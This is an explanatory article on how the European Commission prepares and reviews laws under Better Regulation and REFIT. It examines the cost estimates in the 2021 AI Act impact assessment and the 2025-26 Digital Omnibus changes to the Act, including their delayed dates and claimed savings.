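# EU Better Regulation, REFIT and the Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act

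## How the European Commission prepares and reviews laws

Better Regulation is the set of rules that the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), follows when it prepares, evaluates and revises EU laws. Its best-known tool is the impact assessment, a report in which officials, before proposing a law, define the problem, compare ways of dealing with it and estimate what each would cost and achieve. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, without preparing an impact assessment. The changes, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, have been in force since 27 July 2026, and people still disagree about whether they simplify the AI Act or weaken it.

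The Commission proposes EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, adopt them. These co-legislators can amend a proposal heavily before they agree on it, so the Commission's estimates of the draft's effects may not hold for the final law.

### From the 2002 action plan to the 2021 guidelines

Before 2002 the Commission had several separate schemes for checking the effects of its laws, the earliest from 1986. They had not changed how officials worked, according to Renda's 2022 study for the European Parliament, *Assessment of current initiatives of the European Commission on better regulation*. An action plan of June 2002 replaced them with a single system, which required impact assessments for major proposals and set minimum standards for consulting the public. The advisory group behind the plan had looked to American and British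 practice and favoured cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on a law's costs and benefits. That method suited narrow technical rules better than policies such as asylum. The Commission has since gradually moved towards scoring each option against the law's objectives.

Meanwhile, the Commission was trying to cut the cost of laws already in force. In 2007 it set out to reduce the administrative burden of EU law on businesses by 25%, and in 2012 it declared the target met, with estimated savings of €30.8 billion a year. There is some reason to doubt this figure. *Better regulation* (2021), a Commission policy paper, conceded that the exercise "could not clearly demonstrate its benefits for businesses on the ground". Renda puts the reported cut at 33% and calls it highly criticised.

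The Commission concluded that cutting costs alone had serious drawbacks. In 2012 it launched REFIT, the Regulatory Fitness and Performance programme, under which officials weigh a law's costs against its benefits when they revise it. In May 2015 it introduced a larger package, which included its *Better Regulation Guidelines* and a new Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check the quality of impact assessments. An earlier board had done this since 2006, but its members were senior officials working part-time, according to *Better regulation in Europe*, a paper from the Centre for European Reform, a think-tank. The new board had a wider remit and more members from outside the Commission.

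The Commission issued new Better Regulation guidelines in November 2021 and did not revise them again until 2026. It published its impact assessment of the AI Act in April 2021, under the previous guidelines.

### What goes into an impact assessment

The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) give officials a fixed series of questions to answer. For air pollution from factories, for example, officials first define the problem by asking who breathes the polluted air, how bad the pollution is, what causes it, and whether it would persist without new EU action. They then ask whether the EU has the legal power to act and whether member states could manage on their own. Next, they set objectives, which must be clear enough to use later for comparing options and judging whether the law has worked.

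The options might be a public register of emissions, a legal limit, or a mixture of the two. Officials compare each option with a baseline, which is what would happen if the EU changed nothing. The baseline includes changes expected over time, so if existing national laws will halve the pollution by 2030, officials credit an EU limit only with reductions beyond that. For each option, they estimate the economic, social and environmental effects and who bears them, paying particular attention to small firms and fundamental rights. They quantify these effects where possible and describe the rest in words.

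Officials then compare the options on whether they would meet the objectives, what they would cost, how well they fit with other EU law, and whether they go further than the problem warrants. They may name a preferred option. The commissioners, who take the political decision, can choose a different one, but they must explain why in the explanatory memorandum that accompanies the proposal. Finally, officials plan which data to collect to monitor the law and when to evaluate it. They must also consult the public, normally for 12 weeks.

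Departments have a good deal of freedom in this process. The scholarly article *Assessing the quality of European impact assessments* (2024) links that freedom to confusion about what makes a good assessment.

The Commission must prepare an impact assessment when it has a real choice between options and the initiative is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects or entail significant spending. Officials may ask for a derogation when there is an emergency, a legal deadline that normal planning cannot meet, a need to protect confidential information or, more broadly, "a political imperative to move ahead quickly". The vice-president responsible for Better Regulation decides on requests for politically sensitive initiatives, according to the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), the practical manual that accompanies the guidelines.

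Even under a derogation, Commission staff must produce an analytical document, called a staff working document, that presents the evidence behind the proposal and estimates its costs. They have three months after the Commission adopts the proposal to do so. A document produced after adoption can inform Parliament and the Council, but not the Commission's decision to propose. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board does not review it.

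### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Board has nine full-time members: a chair and four others from the Commission's own services, and four recruits from outside. They serve three years and may not take instructions from anyone. They read every draft impact assessment and issue one of three opinions:

- **Positive:** the department can go ahead, but has to take the Board's recommendations into account.
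- **Positive with reservations:** the draft has important deficiencies. The department can go ahead once it has revised the report to deal with them.
- **Negative:** the draft has serious shortcomings, and the department must rewrite it and submit it again.

After two negative opinions from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a proposal can go ahead only if the vice-president responsible for Better Regulation allows it. The European Commission says no member state gives its own oversight body this much influence, but the Board judges only evidence and reasoning, not political aims. The Centre for European Reform wants the Board to have more staff and more independence. Trade unions think it already has too much power, because its unelected members can hold up a proposal before Parliament sees it.

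Nobody does the equivalent job for Parliament and the Council. Both promised in 2003, and again in 2016, to assess the effects of their own major amendments, but according to Renda they have not done so systematically. He says this is partly because Parliament settles its amendments late, after several committees have worked in parallel, and partly because the final text is negotiated, which makes it hard to compare options neatly. Parliament also agreed in 2016 to take full account of the Commission's assessments, according to its research service, EPRS (2025). A Commission assessment can therefore inform the debate on a law but still be a poor guide to the version that is adopted.

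### Evaluation and REFIT

In an evaluation, the European Commission assesses how a law in force has performed against five criteria. *Effectiveness* is whether the law met its objectives, and *efficiency* is whether its costs were proportionate to its benefits. *Relevance* is whether the objectives still match present needs. *Coherence* is whether the law's parts fit together and fit with other EU rules. *EU added value* is what the law achieved beyond what member states would have achieved separately. A fitness check applies the same questions to several related laws at once, and is better for finding overlaps and adding up the laws' combined costs.

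The Commission's governing principle is "evaluate first", which means it should find out how a law has worked before revising it. In 2021 it reported that over 80% of its impact assessments for revisions drew on an evaluation. It also advises its staff not to evaluate a law until they have at least three years of reasonably full data. Both rules are sensible, but together they leave no good way to revise a new law quickly, as the Commission set out to do with the AI Act.

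Evaluations get lighter scrutiny than impact assessments. The Board reads all fitness checks but only a selection of evaluations, and the department does not have to resubmit after a negative opinion. Renda finds that evaluations so often lack numbers that the Commission cannot use them to check its original cost estimates and improve later ones.

REFIT works through these same reports. Since 2017 the Commission has had to look in every evaluation for provisions it could simplify or drop and, in every proposal to revise a law, to act on such findings or explain why it could not. Officials use the evaluation's results in the impact assessment, estimate the savings where possible, and report them in the explanatory memorandum. Any changes must preserve the law's objectives. The European Commission's *REFIT* page states that the aim is for laws to deliver "at a minimum cost". For example, the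 Commission could merge two forms that ask a factory for the same figures, but dropping the emissions limit because it is expensive would fall outside REFIT.

### One in, one out

In 2021 the Commission added a rule that it should offset new burdens from a proposal by removing equivalent burdens elsewhere in the same policy area. It piloted the rule that year and began applying it fully with its 2022 work programme.

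The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) distinguishes administrative costs from adjustment costs, using air pollution as an example. Keeping a register of emissions is an administrative cost, the cost of supplying or holding information. Installing filters to stay below an emissions limit is an adjustment cost, because it changes how a factory operates. The Commission must offset administrative costs, but it only has to estimate adjustment costs where feasible and compensate for them as far as possible, for example through EU funds that help firms invest.

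To put a figure on administrative costs, officials use the standard cost model:

Administrative cost = Σ(P × Q) for new obligations − Σ(P × Q) for removed obligations

P, the price of doing the task once, is the hourly cost of labour multiplied by the hours the task takes. Q, the number of times firms do the task in a year, is the number of firms multiplied by the number of times each must do it.

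Suppose a new law obliges 10,000 firms to file one report a year. Each report takes 20 hours, and each hour costs €30 (€24 in gross pay, plus the 25% that the Commission adds by default for overheads). The cost per report (P) is €600 and the number of reports a year (Q) is 10,000, so the total cost is €6 million a year. If no firm would have done the work without the law, the Commission has the full €6 million a year to offset. It could do so by abolishing another annual report on which 20,000 firms each spend 10 hours at the same hourly cost.

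Suppose firms would have done a quarter of the work anyway. Officials call that quarter "business as usual" and deduct it, which leaves €4.5 million. This one assumption lowers the estimate by €1.5 million, and the hours per report are usually just as uncertain. The model also assumes that every firm complies and is normally efficient. The results are best read as orders of magnitude, which is how the Commission presents them.

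When it counts costs, the Commission leaves out what public authorities spend, what firms outside the EU spend, and any costs that Parliament, the Council or the member states add to its proposal. It can also carry an offset over to the following year, take it from another policy area, or exempt a law, for instance when it needs to fill a gap in a new field.

### Objections to the offset rule

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) criticised the "one in, one out" rule before the Commission had settled its details. *EU 'Better Regulation' for All* (2020), a resolution of ETUC's executive committee, treats regulation as an investment whose benefits come later and often have no price, and it rejects counting only the costs to businesses. The unions noted that Frans Timmermans, then the Commission's first vice-president, had dismissed the same idea in 2017 for lack of evidence. The Commission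 had now taken it up without a consultation or an impact assessment. The unions also warned that officials might delay repealing an outdated law until they needed to offset a new one.

In *‘One in, one out’, an incongruous approach to the major European challenges*, Van den Abeele argues that reports, labels and statistics are an ordinary part of democratic government, and that the Commission should abolish them case by case rather than to offset new burdens. If the Commission keeps the "one in, one out" rule, he wants it to check whether each substantial cut would reduce protection in health, employment, social policy or the environment.

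The Centre for European Reform, by contrast, wants lighter burdens on business. Writing before Ursula von der Leyen's second term as Commission president, it argued that the rule is too narrow to provide them because the Commission offsets only administrative costs. The factory gets relief for the cost of its register but not for its filters, which may well have cost far more.

The European Commission responded to this kind of criticism in its 2021 policy paper. It said it would not repeal one law for every new one or lower social or environmental standards, and that it would still judge proposals mainly on whether their benefits outweigh their costs. It added that national experience had shown that such rules make officials think harder about how a law will work in practice.

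This rules out the crudest version of the rule but only partly answers the unions' objection. An impact assessment does weigh the benefits of the new law, but the offset counts only costs, so it leaves out any good the abolished report was doing. Renda would limit the rule to "unnecessary costs", those the Commission can remove without losing any benefit, for example by moving a form online. That would answer the unions, but it would also bring the rule close to what REFIT already requires. It would not satisfy the Centre for European Reform, which wants to look beyond administrative costs. Those other costs include the filters, which can't be removed without losing the cleaner air they provide.

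### Whether the rules bind the Commission

The European Commission describes the guidelines as internal instructions to its staff. It says outsiders cannot treat them as "legally binding rules or legal commitments", even where they use words such as "mandatory". The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration against EU institutions, says an institution should apply the rules it has set for itself, whether or not they are law. The Ombudsman took this position in *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, a press release on three such complaints. The Commission can be right that skipping an impact assessment breaches no binding rule in the guidelines, and the Ombudsman can still find that skipping it is maladministration.

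## The impact assessment of the AI Act, 2021

The Commission published its impact assessment of the AI Act alongside the proposal on 21 April 2021. Officials had gathered evidence for about two years, and more than 1,250 people and organisations had commented on the 2020 white paper on AI, which outlined the plan. To estimate the costs, officials relied on a study that the Commission had ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think-tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission reused the resulting figures in 2025 to estimate what firms would save under the Digital Omnibus.

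### Six problems and five options

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) set out six problems. AI could endanger people's safety, and it could violate their fundamental rights, for example if recruitment software discriminated against women. Authorities lacked the powers and resources to check whether AI complied with existing law, and businesses were unsure how that law applied to them. Public mistrust could slow the use of AI in Europe. Finally, member states might each pass their own laws, which would make it harder to sell AI across borders.

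The baseline was to pass no law specifically on AI. In that case, forecasters expected the EU market for AI to be worth between €32 billion and €66 billion in 2025, though the officials warned that a public backlash could make this too optimistic. They compared the baseline with five options:

- **Option 1:** a voluntary EU label for AI that meets certain standards.
- **Option 2:** separate rules for particular sectors or uses, as problems arise.
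- **Option 3:** one law for all sectors, which bans a few practices and sets requirements for high-risk AI systems.
- **Option 3+:** the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI.
- **Option 4:** one law that sets the same requirements for all AI, whatever the risk.

A high-risk AI system is one that the law allows only under strict requirements. It may stand alone, like software that sorts job applications, or form part of a regulated product, like a medical device. Under options 3 and 3+, its provider would have to use suitable training data, keep documentation, inform users, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and robust. Most providers of stand-alone systems would check their own compliance. An outside body would check AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, and systems that identify people remotely in public places.

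### Why the Commission chose option 3+

The officials judged how far each option would improve on the baseline for four objectives. They then asked whether it was cost-effective and proportionate.

| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market | Cost-effective and proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | No better | No better | No better | Partially better | Yes |
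| 2. Sector rules | Partially better | Partially better | Partially better | Partially better | Yes |
| 3. High-risk AI only | Better | Better | Better | Better | Yes |
| 3+. Option 3 with codes | Better | Better | Better | Much better | Yes |
| 4. All AI | Much better | Better | Much better | Better | No |

A voluntary label was weak because providers of the riskiest systems could ignore it. Sector rules might work well for the uses they covered but would leave people unprotected elsewhere. Option 4 scored highest on safety and enforcement, but officials rejected it because most of the extra cost would fall on systems that posed little risk.

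Option 3+ scored higher than option 3 only on the single market. The officials expected the voluntary codes to build trust in AI outside the high-risk category, but admitted that they did not know how many developers would follow them. This is weak evidence for preferring option 3+, though the codes would cost very little if nobody followed them.

A more serious gap is that the officials put no figure on the benefits, although they meant to compare each option's costs with its benefits. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces a table from their draft that lists four benefits: fewer risks to safety and rights, more trust and legal certainty, wider use of AI, and more beneficial applications. The officials considered the reduction in risks and the beneficial applications impossible to quantify. They thought the other two could be calculated in theory,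 but only with much more data or many assumptions. In a footnote to the final assessment, they cited an estimate by Parliament's research service that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, but they did not use it to compare the options.

The Commission had figures for the law's costs but not for its benefits. This gap matters more for judging whether the law was worth its cost than for choosing between options 3 and 4, which have the same requirements and differ mainly in how much AI they cover.

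### How the officials estimated the costs

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the standard cost model, with each hour of work priced at €32. Providing information to users, for instance, would take about 113 hours and cost €3,627. Where necessary, the study added the cost of extra staff and purchases, such as €5,000 for security testing.

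The Commission took over these figures but counted only some of them in its main estimate:

| Requirement | Cost per system | Treatment by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, as a cost to users rather than providers |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, as work that well-run firms do anyway |
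| **Total** | **€29,277** | **€10,780 counted** |

The officials rounded the €10,780 to €10,000. They then deducted about a third for work that firms would do even without the law, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. To estimate the cost for the whole economy, they also needed the size of the AI market, the price of an average system and the share of AI that is high-risk.

Total cost = (AI market ÷ price per system) × cost per system × high-risk share

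The cost estimate is based on an assumed AI market of €65 billion in 2025 and a price of €170,000 per system, which implies about 382,000 systems. At €6,500 per system, compliance would cost about €2.5 billion if the law covered all AI. If 5% to 15% of systems were high-risk, the cost would be between €124 million and €373 million. The European Commission rounded more coarsely at intermediate steps and arrived at €100 million to €500 million for 2025.

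Verification was an additional cost. The officials expected an outside body to spend 1 to 2.5 days reviewing the documents for each system, at a cost of €3,000 to €7,500. They assumed that 5% of all AI would need such a review, and estimated the total at around €100 million.

### How reliable the estimates are

The high-risk share was a guess, and the officials explained that nobody could estimate it precisely because the list of high-risk uses was not final. The total is proportional to the share, so if 30% of AI were high-risk, the upper estimate would double to €1 billion.

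The price of €170,000 is also uncertain. Renda and colleagues took it from the middle of a range of $100,000 to $300,000 found on web pages about the price of AI. They argued that the exact figure mattered little, because the experts they consulted had judged compliance costs as a percentage of it. That is true only if the work of documenting a system falls in proportion to its price. If an average system costs €85,000 and takes as many hours to document, the same market contains twice as many systems and the total compliance cost doubles.

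Renda and colleagues also held a workshop in October 2020, where most of the experts said that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The deduction for work that firms already did also relies on a rough proxy. The team assumed that firms could avoid at most half the cost, and that sectors which used more data were better prepared.

Some of the Commission's choices pushed the estimate up instead. It used the higher of two market forecasts. It also pointed out that firms selling high-risk systems would probably take more care than average even without a law, so the law would add less to their costs.

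The Commission left human oversight out of its total compliance costs, though it expected oversight to cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each system. If every high-risk system in the calculation had just one user, this would add roughly €100 million to €460 million a year, about as much as all the compliance costs the Commission counted.

The Commission also left out the cost of setting up a quality management system (a company's internal procedures for documenting and checking its work), although it said that every provider of a high-risk AI system would need one. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees and no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get its first product certified, then €71,400 a year. These estimates came mainly from one expert on medical software at Philips, though six of the 11 people who answered a workshop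 survey found them the most realistic.

The Commission reasoned that companies facing an outside check would already have a quality management system. This is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a start-up that sells recruitment software. The start-up could check its own compliance and avoid the auditors' fees, but it would still have to set up a quality management system, at a cost that could equal a large part of the €170,000 it spent developing the software.

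### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

The officials submitted their draft to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on 18 November 2020. The Board discussed it on 16 December and gave a negative opinion, with three main objections:

- The draft did not make clear how the law would fit with other planned rules, especially those on liability, which would decide who pays when AI causes harm.
- It described the legal form of the options but not their content. The Board wanted to know why the officials had chosen four practices to ban, how they had drawn up the list of high-risk systems and which alternatives they had rejected.
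- It did not show how large the costs were for the systems that the law would regulate, or whether they would keep small firms out of the market.

The officials resubmitted the report on 23 February 2021, and this time the Board gave a positive opinion, noting "substantial changes and significant improvements". The Commission published the opinion with a cover date of 22 March. In response to the Board's criticisms, the final assessment includes a table of rejected alternatives, a fuller account of the liability rules and a list of indicators for judging whether the law is working.

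The Board still found that the report "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels" and asked the officials to explain where and why they had departed from the supporting study. In the main text of the final version, the officials named the study as their source and gave reasons for leaving out oversight and robustness. They did not explain there why they put verification at €3,000 to €7,500 per system, when Renda and colleagues had estimated €16,800 to €23,000 for a full examination.

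The impact assessment did not settle whether the AI Act would keep small firms out of the market. The European Commission concluded that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). A page later, it accepted that the costs might discourage some of them from entering certain high-risk markets. By its figures, a firm with fewer than ten employees produces an average of €69,000 in value added a year, and complying for a single system would cost 9% to 10% of that.

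### The €31 billion dispute

The Center for Data Innovation, a think-tank, put the cost of the AI Act at €31 billion over five years. The CEPS authors replied that it had misread their study. Adding up the yearly figures that Renda and colleagues give for the EU, using their higher market forecast, shows where the number probably came from:

| What the total covers, 2021 to 2025 | Cost |
|---|---|
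| All AI, with no deduction for existing work | €31.3 billion |
| All AI, after deducting existing work | €24.2 billion |
| High-risk AI only (10%), after deducting existing work | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus outside examination | €4.4 billion |

The study supports its authors on the €31 billion figure. That is roughly what option 4, which the Commission had rejected, would have cost if no firm had already been doing any of the required work. The total also counts costs from 2021, a year before Renda and colleagues assumed the law would take effect. Parliament and the Council adopted the Act only in 2024 and gave firms two years before most of it applied.

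But the study does not fully support the Commission either. Renda and colleagues put the cost of regulating high-risk AI at €1.45 billion for 2025 alone, compared with the Commission's estimate of €200 million to €600 million, including verification. About half of the €1.45 billion is for compliance, in which they included oversight and robustness. The other half is for verification, because they assumed that an outside body would examine every high-risk system.

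The Commission had a good reason to lower the second part, since its proposal let most providers of stand-alone systems check their own systems. Its case for lowering the first part is weaker, because human oversight costs money whether the provider or the user pays for it, and the Commission argued elsewhere in the assessment that providers would pass their costs on to users.

### What Parliament and the Council added

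The Commission's impact assessment covered its own draft, which the co-legislators then changed considerably. The biggest addition concerned general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. Under the final Act, developers of these models must, among other things, publish a summary of the data used to train them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks their models could pose to society.

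The duties on general-purpose models do not fit the 2021 cost model. Renda and colleagues had assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users, and would cover technology further up the supply chain once it was part of such a product. These duties instead apply directly to companies further up that chain. An average price of €170,000 is also of no use for estimating the cost of testing a model that took many millions to train.

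Parliament and the Council also adopted measures that the Commission had considered and rejected. In 2021 the Commission decided not to make users of high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights, because most would already have to carry out a similar assessment under data protection law. The final Act requires public bodies and some private users, such as banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to assess these effects. The Commission had also decided against banning predictive policing, but the Act bans AI that predicts solely from a person's profile or personality whether they will commit a crime.

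Some changes reduced costs. For example, a provider whose system falls within a listed use can avoid the high-risk requirements if the system only performs a narrow task that poses no significant risk. Despite their earlier promises, neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have published an impact assessment of its amendments, so it is hard to say how far such exemptions offset the added duties.

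The Commission proposed the AI Act before it began to apply the "one in, one out" rule fully, and there is no sign that it later offset the Act's administrative costs. Even if it had, it would not have counted the costs of the duties on general-purpose models or the fundamental rights assessments, because Parliament and the Council added these to the Commission's proposal.

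## The Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to law, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, although most of its duties were to start two or three years later. That September Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in new technology, partly because it regulated too heavily. In February 2025 the Commission announced in a policy paper, *A Simpler and Faster Europe*, that it would cut the administrative burden on businesses by 25%, and on small and medium-sized firms by 35%, before its term ends in 2029. The new 25% target matches the one it set in 2007 and amounts to €37.5 billion a year, which implies a total burden of about €150 billion.

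The Commission has pursued these targets largely through omnibuses, proposals that each amend several laws at once. On 19 November 2025 it published two on digital law. One dealt mainly with data, privacy and cybersecurity, and the other, the Digital Omnibus on AI, dealt almost entirely with the AI Act.

Preparations for applying the AI Act were also behind schedule by then. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI. These set out technical ways to meet a law's requirements, and authorities presume that a firm following them complies. The standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Many member states had also missed a deadline that month to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

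The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were still due to apply on 2 August 2026. Firms can comply without harmonised standards, but it is harder. A company selling recruitment software, for example, would have had to decide for itself how to show that its training data were suitable, without knowing whether regulators would agree.

### What the Commission proposed and what became law

The table compares the European Commission's proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), with the law that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

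| Subject | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk AI (originally 2 August 2026) | Rules apply six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Rules apply on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) | The same, but after 12 months, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Rules apply on 2 August 2028 |
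| AI literacy (staff's understanding of AI) | Firms lose their duty to ensure it; the Commission and member states encourage it instead | Firms must support it, but need not guarantee any particular level |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Abolished | Kept, with two fewer entries to fill in |
| Small mid-caps (firms too big to count as SMEs but with fewer than 750 employees) | Get some of the concessions that SMEs have, such as simpler documentation | As proposed |
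| AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | Supervises systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms | Also covers models from the same corporate group, with more exceptions, such as critical infrastructure |
| Sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, for detecting bias | Providers and users of any AI may process it, with safeguards | The same, but only where strictly necessary |
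| Marking AI-generated content (originally 2 August 2026) | Systems already on sale have until 2 February 2027 | They have until 2 December 2026 |
| Machinery | Guidance only | AI requirements move into the EU's machinery law |
| AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | No change | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed over products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal briefing. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. The law took effect on 27 July, three days after publication and six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act.

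Parliament and the Council took the latest start dates allowed under the Commission's proposal and made them fixed. Under the proposal, the rules could have started earlier if the standards were ready, with only six months' notice to firms. Fixed dates make it easier for firms to plan, but they rule out an earlier start. They also no longer depend on the standards, so if these are still missing in December 2027, firms will face the problem that the delay was meant to solve.

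The co-legislators chose a middle course on literacy and registration. A provider that considers its system exempt must still enter it in a public database and say which exemption applies. The provider no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons or list the countries where the system is on sale, but authorities can ask for the full reasoning.

Some of the additions go further than anything in the proposal. The new ban covers AI tools intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image generators that can easily and repeatedly produce such material, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A user breaks the ban only if they make the material on purpose.

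The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The co-legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

### Why the Commission made no impact assessment

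In the memorandum accompanying the proposal, the European Commission described its amendments as "technical in nature" and said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". If that were true, the guidelines would not have required an impact assessment.

The Commission relied on consultations instead. Three public consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, but only one was about AI, and 230 people and organisations answered its questionnaire. A four-week call for evidence on the whole digital package drew 513 more. Businesses and their associations sent 63% of these, NGOs 9% and trade unions 2%. The Commission also received 106 responses from a panel of small firms and held a meeting on the AI Act with ten companies, a business association and two civil society groups.

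Commission staff set out the results and the expected savings in a staff working document. They published it with the proposal, without using the three extra months the guidelines allow.

Some of the amendments the Commission proposed were technical, such as a list of codes for classifying the outside bodies that examine AI systems and a single application form for those bodies. An impact assessment of these would have been a waste of time. The date on which job applicants gain protection against discriminatory recruitment software is much harder to call a technical matter.

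The Commission also had options to compare. In its staff working document, it reported that some businesses wanted the rules to start on time but without penalties for about a year. Others wanted the rules to start 6 to 24 months after the standards were ready, or in some sectors before others. Almost all the NGOs that responded opposed any delay. Officials could have compared these options on cost, legal certainty and protection, as they had compared five options in 2021. Parliament and the Council then chose another option, fixed dates, and also found alternatives to the proposals on literacy and registration.

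The Commission could have made a better case by citing urgency, the issue in the Ombudsman's three cases. When it published the proposal, it had less than nine months to get the law through Parliament and the Council. But it had known since the end of August that the standards were late, and urgency would not explain why the literacy duty had to change at the same time.

The Omnibus is also difficult to reconcile with the Commission's "evaluate first" principle, because it amends the AI Act before the first full evaluation, which the Act still requires by 2 August 2029. But an evaluation could not have helped much with the timetable, because the high-risk rules had not yet started to apply and the problem was whether firms could comply with them at all.

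The literacy duty is different because it had applied since February 2025. Commission staff wrote of a "finding" that it "does not achieve its objective", but their main evidence concerned costs and uncertainty. In a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, 54% said uncertainty about the duty had added to their costs. This supports clarifying the duty, but it does not show whether the companies' employees had learned more about AI.

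### How the Commission estimated the savings

The European Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year, or about 1% of the €37.5 billion target. It added up five items:

| Change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay to the high-risk rules | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
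| Supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Small mid-caps | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Registration | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |

The items add up to about €0.1 million less than the Commission's total, a negligible difference. This sum and the other checks below are the author's own calculations from the Commission's figures.

**AI literacy** is the largest item, at between half and three-quarters of the total. The number of firms comes from official statistics, which show that 13.5% of the EU's 1.65 million firms with ten or more employees use AI. The €1,000 per firm is a guess. In the survey, 36% of those who answered put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at €10,000 to €50,000. The officials reasoned that the average firm would pay far less, because nearly half the respondents had more than 750 employees and many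 firms would train their staff anyway. Both points are reasonable, but they would equally support an estimate of €500 or €2,000.

For the delay, the officials started from the 2021 estimate that the high-risk rules would cost €200 million to €600 million a year with verification. They asked the surveyed companies how much more the rules would cost without harmonised standards. Of those that answered, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure.

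The Commission does not explain how it turned these answers into an average of 34%. Using 80% for the top group and the midpoints for the next two gives exactly that number, provided that the companies without an answer count as expecting no increase:

(0.20 × 80) + (0.133 × 65) + (0.267 × 35) + (0.40 × 0) = 34

Treating "don't know" as zero is a mistake. Without the companies that gave that answer, the average is about 57%, and the saving rises to between €113 million and €340 million a year.

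The small sample is the bigger weakness. The survey had 44 responses, and companies could choose which sections to answer. The Commission does not say how many answered this question, but the percentages are possible only with 15 or 30 companies. Either three or six companies therefore expected the largest increase, and their answers account for almost half of the 34%. The starting figure is also doubtful, because some participants at the meeting with companies put the cost of compliance at €100,000 or more per high-risk system, ten times the 2021 figure.

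The officials assumed that simpler documents would save each affected small mid-cap a quarter of the €8,000 it would otherwise spend on documentation and information for users. They put the number of these firms at 1,250. They said they started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers make high-risk systems. Those assumptions give about 520 firms. Leaving out the 41% gives 1,267, so the officials probably forgot that step. Correcting the error reduces the saving from €2.5 million to about €1 million, which hardly affects the total. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board might have caught the error if it had reviewed the document.

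### What is left of the savings in the final law

The Commission's estimate is for its proposal, but Parliament and the Council kept a softer AI literacy duty. If that duty costs firms as much as the old one, the estimated savings fall to between €74 million and €210 million a year. The actual savings are probably higher, since firms no longer have to determine what counts as a "sufficient" level of literacy, but nobody appears to have estimated by how much.

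Almost all of the remaining saving comes from the delay and is temporary, but the Commission lists it as recurring. The Commission puts the total saving for businesses from the two digital omnibuses at up to €5.05 billion by 2029, which equals the one-off savings plus exactly three years of the annual ones. That total therefore includes €612 million for the delay, or €204 million a year. But the delay lasts only 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products. Even a 16-month delay for every system would save at most €272 million at the Commission's rate.

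These savings may also not be administrative, although the Commission describes them that way. Training staff and improving a system's data look more like adjustment costs, which the burden-reduction targets do not cover.

### What the estimate leaves out

Some omissions make the savings look too small. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms set up a simpler quality management system, a concession previously limited to firms with fewer than ten employees. The Commission expected this to help about 7,000 more companies but did not estimate how much they would save. Renda and colleagues found in 2021 that such systems could be among the largest costs of complying with the Act. If each company saved €10,000, the total would be €70 million.

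Other omissions make the savings look too large. Some firms had already spent money preparing for August 2026, and the delay reduces their advantage over competitors that had waited. The estimate also excludes the cost of duties that Parliament and the Council added, such as the safeguards image generators now need.

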